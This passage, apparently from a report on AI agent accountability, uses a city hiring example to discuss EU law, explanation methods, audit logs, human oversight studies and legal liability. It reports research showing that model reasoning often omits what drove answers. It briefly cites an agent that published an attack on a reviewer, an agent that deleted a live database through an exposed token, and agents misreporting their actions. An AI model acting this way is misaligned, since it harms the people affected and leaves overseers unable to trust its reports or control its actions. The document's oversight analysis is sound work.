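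A provider that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for a small company, whichever is lower). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

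From December 2027, Article 26(11) will also require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The city will have to tell applicants this even if a recruiter signs every letter. It can combine this notice with the disclosure under Article 50.

### Telling the deployer how the agent works

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that enable the deployer to interpret the system's output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

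These instructions can't fully describe an agent that the deployer later changes. If the city connects the agent to its personnel files, the provider's figures for accuracy and risk may no longer hold. The city should also ask which tools the agent had when the provider measured those figures.

UK regulators already expect deployers to look beyond the instructions. The ICO's November report on advertising found that organisations increasingly depend on suppliers for information about their systems, and that they need evidence about data sources, purposes and controls, not just labels or contractual promises. The city could ask for the provider's test results and a few complete trajectories from the city's own trial.

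### Two rulings on explaining a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed, with safeguards, if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under Article 15, people can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice determine the scope of these rights.

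*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it had not made the decision, since the lender chose whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

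The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it did not produce, and the agency, which could, would not have to.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A telephone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check judged her creditworthiness too low. The court held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

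The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

### Applying the rulings to a chain of agents

Neither case involved an agent, so applying them to one is an inference. Suppose the city uses three agents to recruit a housing officer, followed by a recruiter:

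| Link in the chain | What it does | Is this a decision about an applicant under *SCHUFA*? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements agent | Turns the advertisement into a list of requirements | Probably not, since it processes no applicant's data |
| Scoring agent | Gives each applicant a score out of 100 | Yes, if the later links rely heavily on the score |
| Shortlisting agent | Drops everyone who scores below 60 | Very probably, since no person reviews the result |
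| Recruiter | Chooses from the remaining applicants | A human decision, but only about people on the shortlist |

Although a recruiter makes the final choice, Article 22 applies to applicants whom the agent's score ruled out before a recruiter saw them. It may also apply to shortlisted applicants, because a recruiter who always picks the highest scorers is drawing strongly on the scores. The city can check for this by counting how often recruiters depart from the agent's ranking.

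If Article 22 applies, the city needs one of the three legal grounds for the automated decision and must explain the decision. The city has this duty to explain because it is the controller, although only the software firm may know how the scoring works. A firm that builds applicant profiles to sell to several employers would be a controller itself, like SCHUFA, and would have to answer applicants directly.

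Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The deployer must explain the role the high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision, even if a person carefully considered the system's output.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rules out sending an applicant the whole trajectory. But an explanation of the last step alone would also be inadequate, because "your score was 41 and the cutoff was 60" doesn't tell an applicant why the score was 41. The city has to trace their data back through the chain. For the experienced applicant in the housing officer example, the explanation might read:

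> An AI agent compared your application with a list of requirements. The list wrongly included a degree as an essential requirement, and you do not have one. Your 15 years of experience did not count towards this requirement. You scored 41 out of 100, and the system removed applicants who scored below 60. In repeated tests, the same application with a degree scored above 60 almost every time.

The applicant can use this to contest the decision. But to write it, the city must know what happened, and it could learn that from several sources.

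### Can the model explain itself?

The easiest way to get an explanation of an agent's actions is from the agent itself. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can also ask a model afterwards why it did something. The later explanation is weaker evidence because the model writes new text that seems to fit the result instead of retrieving a stored record of why it acted. Even reasoning written beforehand may leave out what drove the answer.

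Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

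When the researchers trained a model by rewarding correct answers on hard tasks, its reasoning became more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

At these rates, an agent's reasoning not mentioning a factor is poor evidence that the factor had no influence on the decision. Suppose an applicant's name influenced 10% of the agent's decisions, and the reasoning mentions the name in a quarter of those cases and in no others. If the reasoning for a particular decision does not mention the name, the chance that the name influenced it falls only from 10% to 7.7% (0.075 / 0.975).

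Later in 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, models almost always wrote out their use of it. Written reasoning may therefore be quite good at revealing a complicated plan, such as one for getting round a security control. It is less reliable for revealing the influence of simple cues, such as a woman's name on a CV.

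Hiring experiments support this distinction. In the 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, the models' reasoning showed no sign that race or sex had influenced their biased decisions. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, changing a name could change the suggested pay while the wording of the explanation stayed much the same.

The 2025 percentages and the salary experiment's results come from older models, so they should not be applied to the agent the city is buying. The city could run the hint test itself by adding a remark such as "the head of department likes this candidate" to some past applications. If the scores rise and the reasoning does not mention the remark, the city knows not to rely on the reasoning for explanations.

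Providers may also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which adds another chance of error. The UK regulator accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning can make answers more accurate but cautions that a model can still invent things, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

### Three other kinds of explanation

#### Attribution to input features

Attribution methods divide a result among the facts that went into it. A common one uses Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of sharing the gains from cooperation. Each fact gets the average amount it adds to the score across every possible order of adding the facts.

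Suppose an application for a bus driver's job scores 30 with neither a licence nor experience, 50 with only the licence, 40 with only the experience, and 80 with both. The licence's share is:

φ = ½ (50 − 30) + ½ (80 − 40) = 30

The experience gets 20 by the same method, and together they account for the whole increase from 30 to 80.

This works well for a scoring model with a few fixed fields, but an agent reads free text and may use many facts. Twenty facts give more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and each would need several runs because an agent's results vary. Assessors can estimate the shares from a sample, but removing facts at random creates applications that the agent would never meet in practice.

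An agent's intermediate notes are another problem. If an assessor applies the method only to the scoring step, it may correctly show that the missing degree lowered the housing officer's score, but it will not show that the degree became a requirement because another agent misread the advertisement.

#### Replay with one fact changed

The city can test an explanation directly through replay, which means rerunning the agent on the same application with one fact changed and comparing the results. This applies paired testing, a method for detecting discrimination, to one person's case. It also fits *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* well, because it shows how different data would have changed the outcome.

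As in other paired tests, one run of each version is not enough. If the applicant passes in 1 of 20 runs without a degree and in 19 of 20 with one, the degree almost certainly made the difference. If the applicant passes in 9 runs without a degree and 12 with one, the gap could easily be due to chance. Changing one fact at a time can also miss combinations, for example if either a degree or a professional certificate would have been enough.

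A faithful replay needs the original model, instructions, notes and tool results. A new model may not take the same steps, so the city should run the replay soon after a complaint, or require the provider to keep old models available for as long as applicants can contest a decision. The replay must also run in a closed copy of the city's systems, or it could send the applicant a second rejection.

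#### A plain record of actions

A log records what the agent opened, wrote and sent, so it can show that some explanations are false. If a rejection letter cites poor references but the agent never opened them, the letter is wrong, whatever reasoning the agent states. The log can't show how the model weighed what it read, because opening a document doesn't prove that the document affected the decision.

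| Explanation | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | Finding leads, and revealing complicated plans | May omit the real cause |
| Attribution | Scores based on a few fixed fields | Costly for an agent, and misses errors in earlier steps |
| Replay | Testing whether one fact mattered to one person | Needs the original configuration and repeated runs |
| Record of actions | Establishing what happened and in what order | Doesn't show why the model made a choice |

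In practice the city would combine these methods. The log shows that the applicant's score depended on an incorrect list, the stated reasoning suggests that the degree mattered, and the replay tests whether it did. Attribution is probably worth doing only if the city has a separate scoring model.

### What the UK regulator asked in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 the ICO, the UK regulator, opened a call for evidence on agentic AI, asking organisations how they produce such explanations in practice. It accepted responses until 20 November. Each of the call's six themes sets out a challenge, the regulator's expectations and the evidence the regulator wants (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

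*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests. Eight are about transparency, more than any other theme. Data security, accountability and automated decision-making have five each, lawful processing has four, and fairness and purpose limitation together have three. There are also seven general questions, including one about whether uncertainty over data protection has delayed or stopped any deployments.

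In its transparency requests, the regulator asks about summaries after each task and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. Under data security, it asks about tamper-evident, structured logs that record the agent's identity with each action. It also asks how logs can support lawful decisions made in several stages, which is the same problem as the chain of hiring agents.

A summary after each task would help a recruiter who has no time to read a whole trajectory. But an agent that writes its own summary may leave things out or invent them, as it may when it states its reasoning. The city should have ordinary software generate a list of actions from the log, and let the agent add comments separately.

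The call for evidence creates no new duties. Its results will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The requests suggest what the code may cover, but the ICO may not require everything it asks about, such as tamper-evident logs. The ICO has been firmer about responsibility. *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

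### What a log entry can show

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under Article 12, the logs must help people to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and trace how it works. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act does not prescribe the fields in a hiring agent's log. For the step that rejected the housing officer applicant, an entry could look like this:

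| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position and time | Entry 14 of 31, 10:42:07 |
| Task | Screen applications for vacancy H-207, housing officer |
| Agent | City-Recruit-02, scoring agent |
| Acting for | Head of recruitment |
| Versions | Model 4.1, instructions 17 |
| Information read | Application A-0412, CV A-0412, requirements list from entry 3 |
| Tool and action | Applications database: write score and status |
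| Result | Score 41, cutoff 60, status "not shortlisted" |
| Stated reason | "No degree" |
| Human approval | None |
| Fingerprint of previous entry | 7c1e…b904 |

An auditor would trace the stated reason back to entry 3, where the list of requirements reads "degree required". The advertisement asked for "a degree or equivalent experience", so this is the error. The entry also shows that the agent read the CV describing 15 years of experience, so it had evidence against its own list. The auditor could then search the log for every score that used entry 3 to find other applicants who may need a second look.

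The auditor can also see which version of the instructions was in use and that nobody approved the result. If someone had changed the cutoff from 50 to 60 that morning, a separate entry should record who did it.

The entry doesn't prove that the missing degree caused the low score, so the city would still need a replay. It also doesn't show whether the applicant received the rejection or took another job because of it. If the log contains only a link to the requirements list and the agent has since overwritten that list, the most important evidence is gone, so the log should link to a saved version.

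The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, because an agent may report an action that never took place.

### Making changes visible

A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect later changes. The usual method gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from its contents. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Here eₜ is the new entry, hₜ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that calculates fingerprints. If someone changes "none" to "approved by recruiter" in entry 14, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 15.

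Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint and hide the change. The city can prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside body each day, since the altered log would no longer match it. The fingerprints contain no readable information about applicants. But this method can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether the agent acted through an account that nobody was logging, so an auditor should also compare the log with independent records, such as those of the mail server.

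### Identifying the agent

City staff recognize the name "City-Recruit-02", but it does not show an applicant that an email came from the city's agent, because anyone could use the name. The applicant needs a way to verify the sender, and staff need to know exactly which agent took each action.

The identifier in the log should distinguish the agent from its model and from the account it uses. Several agents may run on the same model, and an agent's model may change. If several agents share a mailbox, the account name alone will not show which of them sent a message. According to Rijo, the ICO's requests include agent identifiers with six parts.

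For people outside, the European Commission suggests verifiable credentials. A trusted organisation issues an electronic statement identifying the agent and what it is authorised to do, and the recipient's software checks that the statement is genuine. The Commission says the EU's digital identity wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets could store these statements. It expects verification only as far as feasible, so the city can begin with a clear label, a telephone number and a reference that applicants can check on its website.

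A chain of agents also needs a common task number. If the city's agent asks a clinic's agent to arrange a medical examination, both logs should contain that number. Otherwise an auditor who finds a cancelled appointment in one system may be unable to connect it to the instruction in the other. The clinic's log should also show that the city's agent was acting for the head of recruitment and had permission only to book.

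Identification has risks for private people, because companies could track a personal agent's owner from shop to shop if the agent used the same identifier everywhere. A buyer's agent may need to prove that a real person will pay for the pram without revealing that person's name to every seller. A credential could confirm the agent's authority while the issuer kept the owner's identity private, releasing it only for a good legal reason. This would still have helped Shambaugh, provided the issuer had checked the operator's identity.

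### Full logs and data minimisation

Detailed logs make an agent's actions easier to explain, but they also increase the amount of personal data the organisation holds. The GDPR requires controllers to limit personal data to what is necessary and to keep it no longer than necessary. If the hiring agent reads each CV at ten steps and the log copies everything it reads, the log will contain ten copies of each CV. If the agent opens a sickness record by mistake, a full log will contain that record too.

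An organisation also can't avoid the problem by keeping almost no records, because an applicant who asks what the agent did with their CV is entitled to an answer. In *Agentic AI*, the law firm Prettys advises organisations to record data access and decision points, and to create audit trails they can use to answer people's requests for their data. It warns that adding these controls after deployment is much harder.

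The city can reduce the conflict by storing each document once and having the log refer to that copy. A reasonable arrangement might be:

| Material | How long to keep it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, times, versions and approvals | At least six months, and longer if a dispute may follow | Auditors and the responsible manager |
| Saved CVs and messages that affected a decision | Until the period for challenging it ends | Staff handling a complaint |
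| Full text of routine steps, such as calendar searches | A few weeks, unless there is an incident | Technical staff investigating a fault |
| Sensitive records opened by mistake | Delete the contents promptly, but record that it happened | Data protection officer |

These periods are suggestions, except for the six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems. Once that duty takes effect, the city would have to check that none of the shorter periods apply to those logs. A court case can also require the city to keep records it would normally delete.

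If the log stores a fingerprint of the CV instead of the CV itself, the CV can be deleted without breaking the chain of fingerprints. For short entries, someone could still guess the original by trying likely answers until a fingerprint matches. To prevent this, the system can add a secret random value to the entry before calculating its fingerprint, then delete that value along with the document.

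Each kind of record also needs a stated purpose. According to NAVEX, a compliance company, the UK regulator encourages organisations to specify a purpose for every stage of an agent's development and use. The city may keep trajectories to investigate complaints, but it would need to consider separately whether the provider may train a new model on them. The logs also contain data about recruiters, including how quickly they approve results and how often they overrule the agent. If managers use those figures to rank staff, recruiters may be reluctant to spend time on doubtful cases.

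## Can the human overseer answer for what the agent does?

If an applicant for the housing officer job complains about a rejection, the city can also use the log of approvals to find which recruiter approved it and hold that person responsible. Whether this is fair depends on what the recruiter could know and change at the time. Philosophers have debated this kind of problem for over twenty years, and researchers now have some evidence of how well people supervise AI in practice.

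### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. The argument has five steps:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for using it. If the machine does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible.
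3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour in response to surroundings the manufacturer never saw. If it learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do in a particular case.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody meets the conditions for blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach an optimum, but could not have predicted that wait.

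Matthias argues that if an expert were always available to check everything the machine does, nobody would need the machine. Supervision also fails when the machine has better information than the supervisor or acts too quickly.

The third step needs changing for today's agents, because it relies on learning and the language model inside an agent usually stays the same during use. The agent's individual actions are still hard to predict, because it chooses what to do, adds to its memory and reads material that nobody selected for it. The argument can therefore rest on unpredictability instead.

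### Replies to the argument

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, argues that people can be to blame for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. Suppose a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. Most people would still hold them responsible, because the driver knew the risk and chose to drive. According to the chapter, someone who deploys an autonomous system is in a similar position. To be responsible, they need only foresee the kind of accident that could happen, not the particular one.

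This reply works well for hiring. A city that buys a screening agent knows the agent may reject good applicants, so the managers who chose to use it are responsible for that risk. The reply is less convincing in Scott Shambaugh's case, because in February 2026 a hobbyist who asked an agent to fix bugs might not have expected it to publish an attack on a reviewer. According to the chapter, a gap in responsibility can still remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm and nobody should have. But now that the attack is public, later operators have less excuse for not foreseeing a similar one.

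An organisation can also assign responsibility in advance. If the head of recruitment owns the risk of unfair rejection, they have a duty to look for such cases and are at fault if they never do. However, this duty does not necessarily come with control, and if the head of recruitment has no time or budget for checks, the city has only decided who will be blamed.

Some apparent gaps in responsibility arise because many people share a task. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987. The assistant boatman had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed.

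The deletion of PocketOS's database looks similar. Someone stored a powerful access token where the agent could read it, and apparently nobody had to confirm the deletion. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that an agent's "decision" to delete a live system always reflects people's choices about permissions, training and deployment. Calling the agent autonomous draws attention away from those choices. They also accept that no single person controls all of them. Good logs can help divide responsibility among several people, but not if none of them is responsible.

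*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap would not always matter. A programmer can stop an algorithm from ignoring women's applications even if nobody is punished. But someone must first have a reason to look for the problem, and the prospect of blame is one.

For an organisation like the city, the first reply seems the most convincing. It holds the managers who deployed the agent responsible, which does not mean blaming the recruiter who approved its work.

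### The moral crumple zone

In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. This protects the technology's reputation but harms its nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news reports blamed human error, and the operators had made serious mistakes, including shutting off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters.

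Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap because someone does get blamed, but it is either the wrong person or someone who deserves only part of the blame. In the housing officer example, nothing on the recruiter's screen showed that the agent had misread the advertisement. If the city blamed the recruiter for approving the shortlist, it would be using the recruiter as a moral crumple zone.

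### What the law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

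- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and that rule has exceptions. Neither article applies yet.

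Under the GDPR, a decision is not "based solely on automated processing" if a person is meaningfully involved in it. Guidance from EU data protection authorities rules out token involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The UK added a requirement of "meaningful human involvement" to its law in 2025. A recruiter who approves every score without opening an application would not be meaningfully involved.

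Article 14 mainly covers what overseers are able to do, and sets no minimum for how many mistakes they must catch. A provider could supply a warning about automation bias, a clear interface and a stop button, and recruiters might still approve almost everything. The city therefore needs evidence of how its overseers behave.

### Do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

#### Biased recommendations

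In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a biased hiring system. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 members of the public in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations from simulated AI systems that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

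Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched them. For high-status jobs, when the system favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. When the system recommended only White candidates, participants favoured them 90% of the time, and when it recommended only the other group, participants favoured that group about as often. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

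The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could let the AI break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The system also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so these results don't show that people will accept any recommendation. But bias can enter real hiring the same way, because many applicants are nearly equal and a recruiter who accepts each reasonable-looking suggestion may never notice the pattern.

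#### Professional recruiters

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of real recruitment, is more encouraging. It covers 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could look at a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching for others themselves. Kaya and Bogers calculated selection-rate ratios for several groups of candidates.

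| Candidates | Ratio of women's to men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.71 |
| Candidates whom recruiters chose from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Everyone contacted, including from recruiters' own searches | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |

The first three rows cover the 37,070 jobs for which recruiters looked at the list. The recruiters' choices reduced the gap between men and women but did not remove it.

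These recruiters did better than the participants in the American experiment, possibly because they were professionals, could search for other candidates, and used software that hid names, photographs and gender. They also chose when to use the AI's list, so the jobs in the last row may differ from the others. Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance relative to all the available CVs, not whether recruiters chose the best candidates. They also cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, so reliable systems may make skilled people less careful.

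#### Approving an agent's actions

Neither study tested an agent that repeatedly asks for permission. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most requests are probably safe, and if 1% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

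Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check using a second model blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that asking people to approve more actions can make each approval less reliable.

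In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, so the figures don't show how often they prevented harm.

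People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those users may just have changed their minds, but the difference is still another reason to have a recruiter check the agent's list of requirements rather than every file it opens.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent design contributes to poor oversight. Companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them few ways to do it well, and long use of automation weakens the skills that reviewers need. The paper calls for developers and deployers to support reviewers' judgement and counteract this loss of skill. The city could, for example, have recruiters assess some applications before seeing the agent's scores.

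### How much can one person check?

Suppose 200 people apply for a vacancy and the agent takes ten actions for each, such as opening a CV, saving a note or writing a score. It completes these 2,000 actions in an hour. A recruiter who spends 50 minutes of each hour reviewing can complete:

reviews per hour = 50 / *t*

where *t* is the number of minutes per review. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified CV, to match the time pressure of real screening. At that speed, the recruiter can check 50 actions an hour, or 2.5% of what the agent does in that time.

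A proper check of a screening decision takes longer, because the recruiter has to compare the application with both the advertisement and the agent's reasons. At four minutes each, the recruiter can check 12 or 13 an hour, equal to about 0.6% of the agent's actions. The workload for the whole vacancy depends on what the recruiter checks:

| What the recruiter checks | Number | Minutes each | Total time | Share of the agent's actions |
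|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 1 | 40 hours | 100% |
| Every screening decision | 200 | 4 | 16 hours | 10% |
| A random sample of decisions | 20 | 4 | 1.6 hours | 1% |
| The list of requirements | 1 | 10 | 12 minutes | 0.05% |

The times per review are assumptions, which the city should replace with its own measurements. The last column is a poor guide to importance. In the housing officer example, the list of requirements counted as a single action, but it caused every mistaken rejection.

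The city could have every screening decision checked. At 3,000 applications a year, this would take 240 hours, or six working weeks. But a recruiter might assess the applications just as quickly without the agent, in which case the city would save little or nothing on screening. Matthias makes a similar point about the expert who makes the machine unnecessary.

Coverage is also only half of the calculation:

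share of mistakes stopped = share reviewed × share of reviewed mistakes that the reviewer catches

If recruiters had to approve every action and caught mistakes at the same rate as in the coding experiment, they would stop 13.6% of them. If they instead reviewed a random fifth of actions and caught a hypothetical 80% of the mistakes in those, they would stop 16% of all mistakes (0.2 × 0.8) with far fewer reviews. The city could measure its recruiters' actual rate by occasionally adding a known mistake to their queue, after telling them that it does this.

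### Choosing a form of oversight

**Approval only for irreversible actions** gives people fewer requests to consider. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models were irreversible. At that rate, a recruiter would approve 16 of the 2,000 actions, which would take about 77 minutes at 4.8 minutes each. But about half of those tool calls were for software engineering, and hiring can involve a larger share of irreversible actions. If the agent rejected 180 of the 200 applicants, the rejection letters alone would make up 9% of its actions and take more than 14 hours to review. The city has a good reason to keep rejections with recruiters, but it shouldn't expect the review to be quick.

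Sampling works well for finding mistakes that affect many people. If a false requirement makes 60 of 200 decisions wrong, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only four decisions are wrong, for unrelated reasons, the same size sample has only about a 35% chance of including any. Sampling protects applicants only if recruiters check the sample before the letters go out and then look for similar cases.

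**The power to stop** the agent depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to react, an agent taking 2,000 actions an hour will take more than 300 before it is stopped. The PocketOS deletion was over in seconds, so a stop button would have been useless. The city can give recruiters more time by holding outgoing letters for a day, so that one who finds a mistake that afternoon can cancel the letter before it goes out.

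An automated check can review every action without fatigue, but it will miss some harmful ones and may make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The city could sensibly have a recruiter approve the list of requirements, hold all rejections for a day, and check a random sample before releasing them. If the sample contained a serious mistake, the recruiter would stop the whole batch. This would take about two hours per vacancy. It would miss some isolated mistakes, so applicants would still need an easy way to ask for a review.

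### Who answers for what

The city has already named an owner for each serious risk, but other people have to support the owners and check their work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, covers four roles in managing risk. The code is for companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose AI models, not for organisations that use agents, but the city could borrow the division:

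| Role | Who could hold it in the city | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Senior manager responsible for the agent | Deciding to deploy it and providing enough staff |
| Risk ownership | Heads of recruitment and IT | Choosing suitable checks and acting on the results |
| Support and monitoring | Risk or compliance team | Tracking errors, complaints and reviewers' workload |
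| Assurance | Internal auditor who does not report to the risk owners | Testing whether the checks work |

The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For the city, time matters most. If the head of recruitment schedules one hour for 200 screening decisions, each gets 18 seconds, and the head of recruitment should answer for the mistakes that follow.

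A recruiter should answer for a review only if they had the relevant information, enough time, suitable training and the authority to overrule the agent. A recruiter who had all of these and approved a rejection without opening the application is at fault. The recruiter in the housing officer example is not at fault, because the screen did not show the information they needed.

The city should also let recruiters record that they approved a batch without enough time to check it. These notes would show the head of recruitment that oversight was failing. Anyone who received several of them and changed nothing could no longer say the harm was unforeseeable.

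## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm?

If recruiters had warned the head of recruitment that they had no time to check the agent's work, their notes would help an applicant suing the city. The applicant would have to sue the city, the software firm or another person or organisation, because no legal system treats an AI agent as a person. An agent also owns nothing, so it could not pay compensation.

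In law, the word "agent" has long meant a person or company that acts for someone else, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, a summary that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The software firm could therefore be the city's legal agent, but the firm's AI agent could not.

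### Contracts and false statements

To win a contract claim, a person must prove that there was an agreement, that the other side broke it and that this caused a loss. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two parties' software, including AI agents, form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the city's agent promises to refund an applicant's train fare to an interview, the city will probably have to pay.

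A party can often escape a contract if the other side knew that it rested on a serious mistake, but it is unclear whose knowledge counts when software made the deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one company's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange broke its contract by reversing the trades. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program could only follow its instructions. This test is a poor fit for an agent built on a language model, since no programmer chose its offers. If the city's agent offered a candidate double the usual salary, a court might instead ask whether the candidate must have noticed the mistake.

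A false statement can lead to liability without a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. A page linked from the answer gave the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt had to prove that:

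- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care;
- the statement was false, and the airline was careless in making it;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

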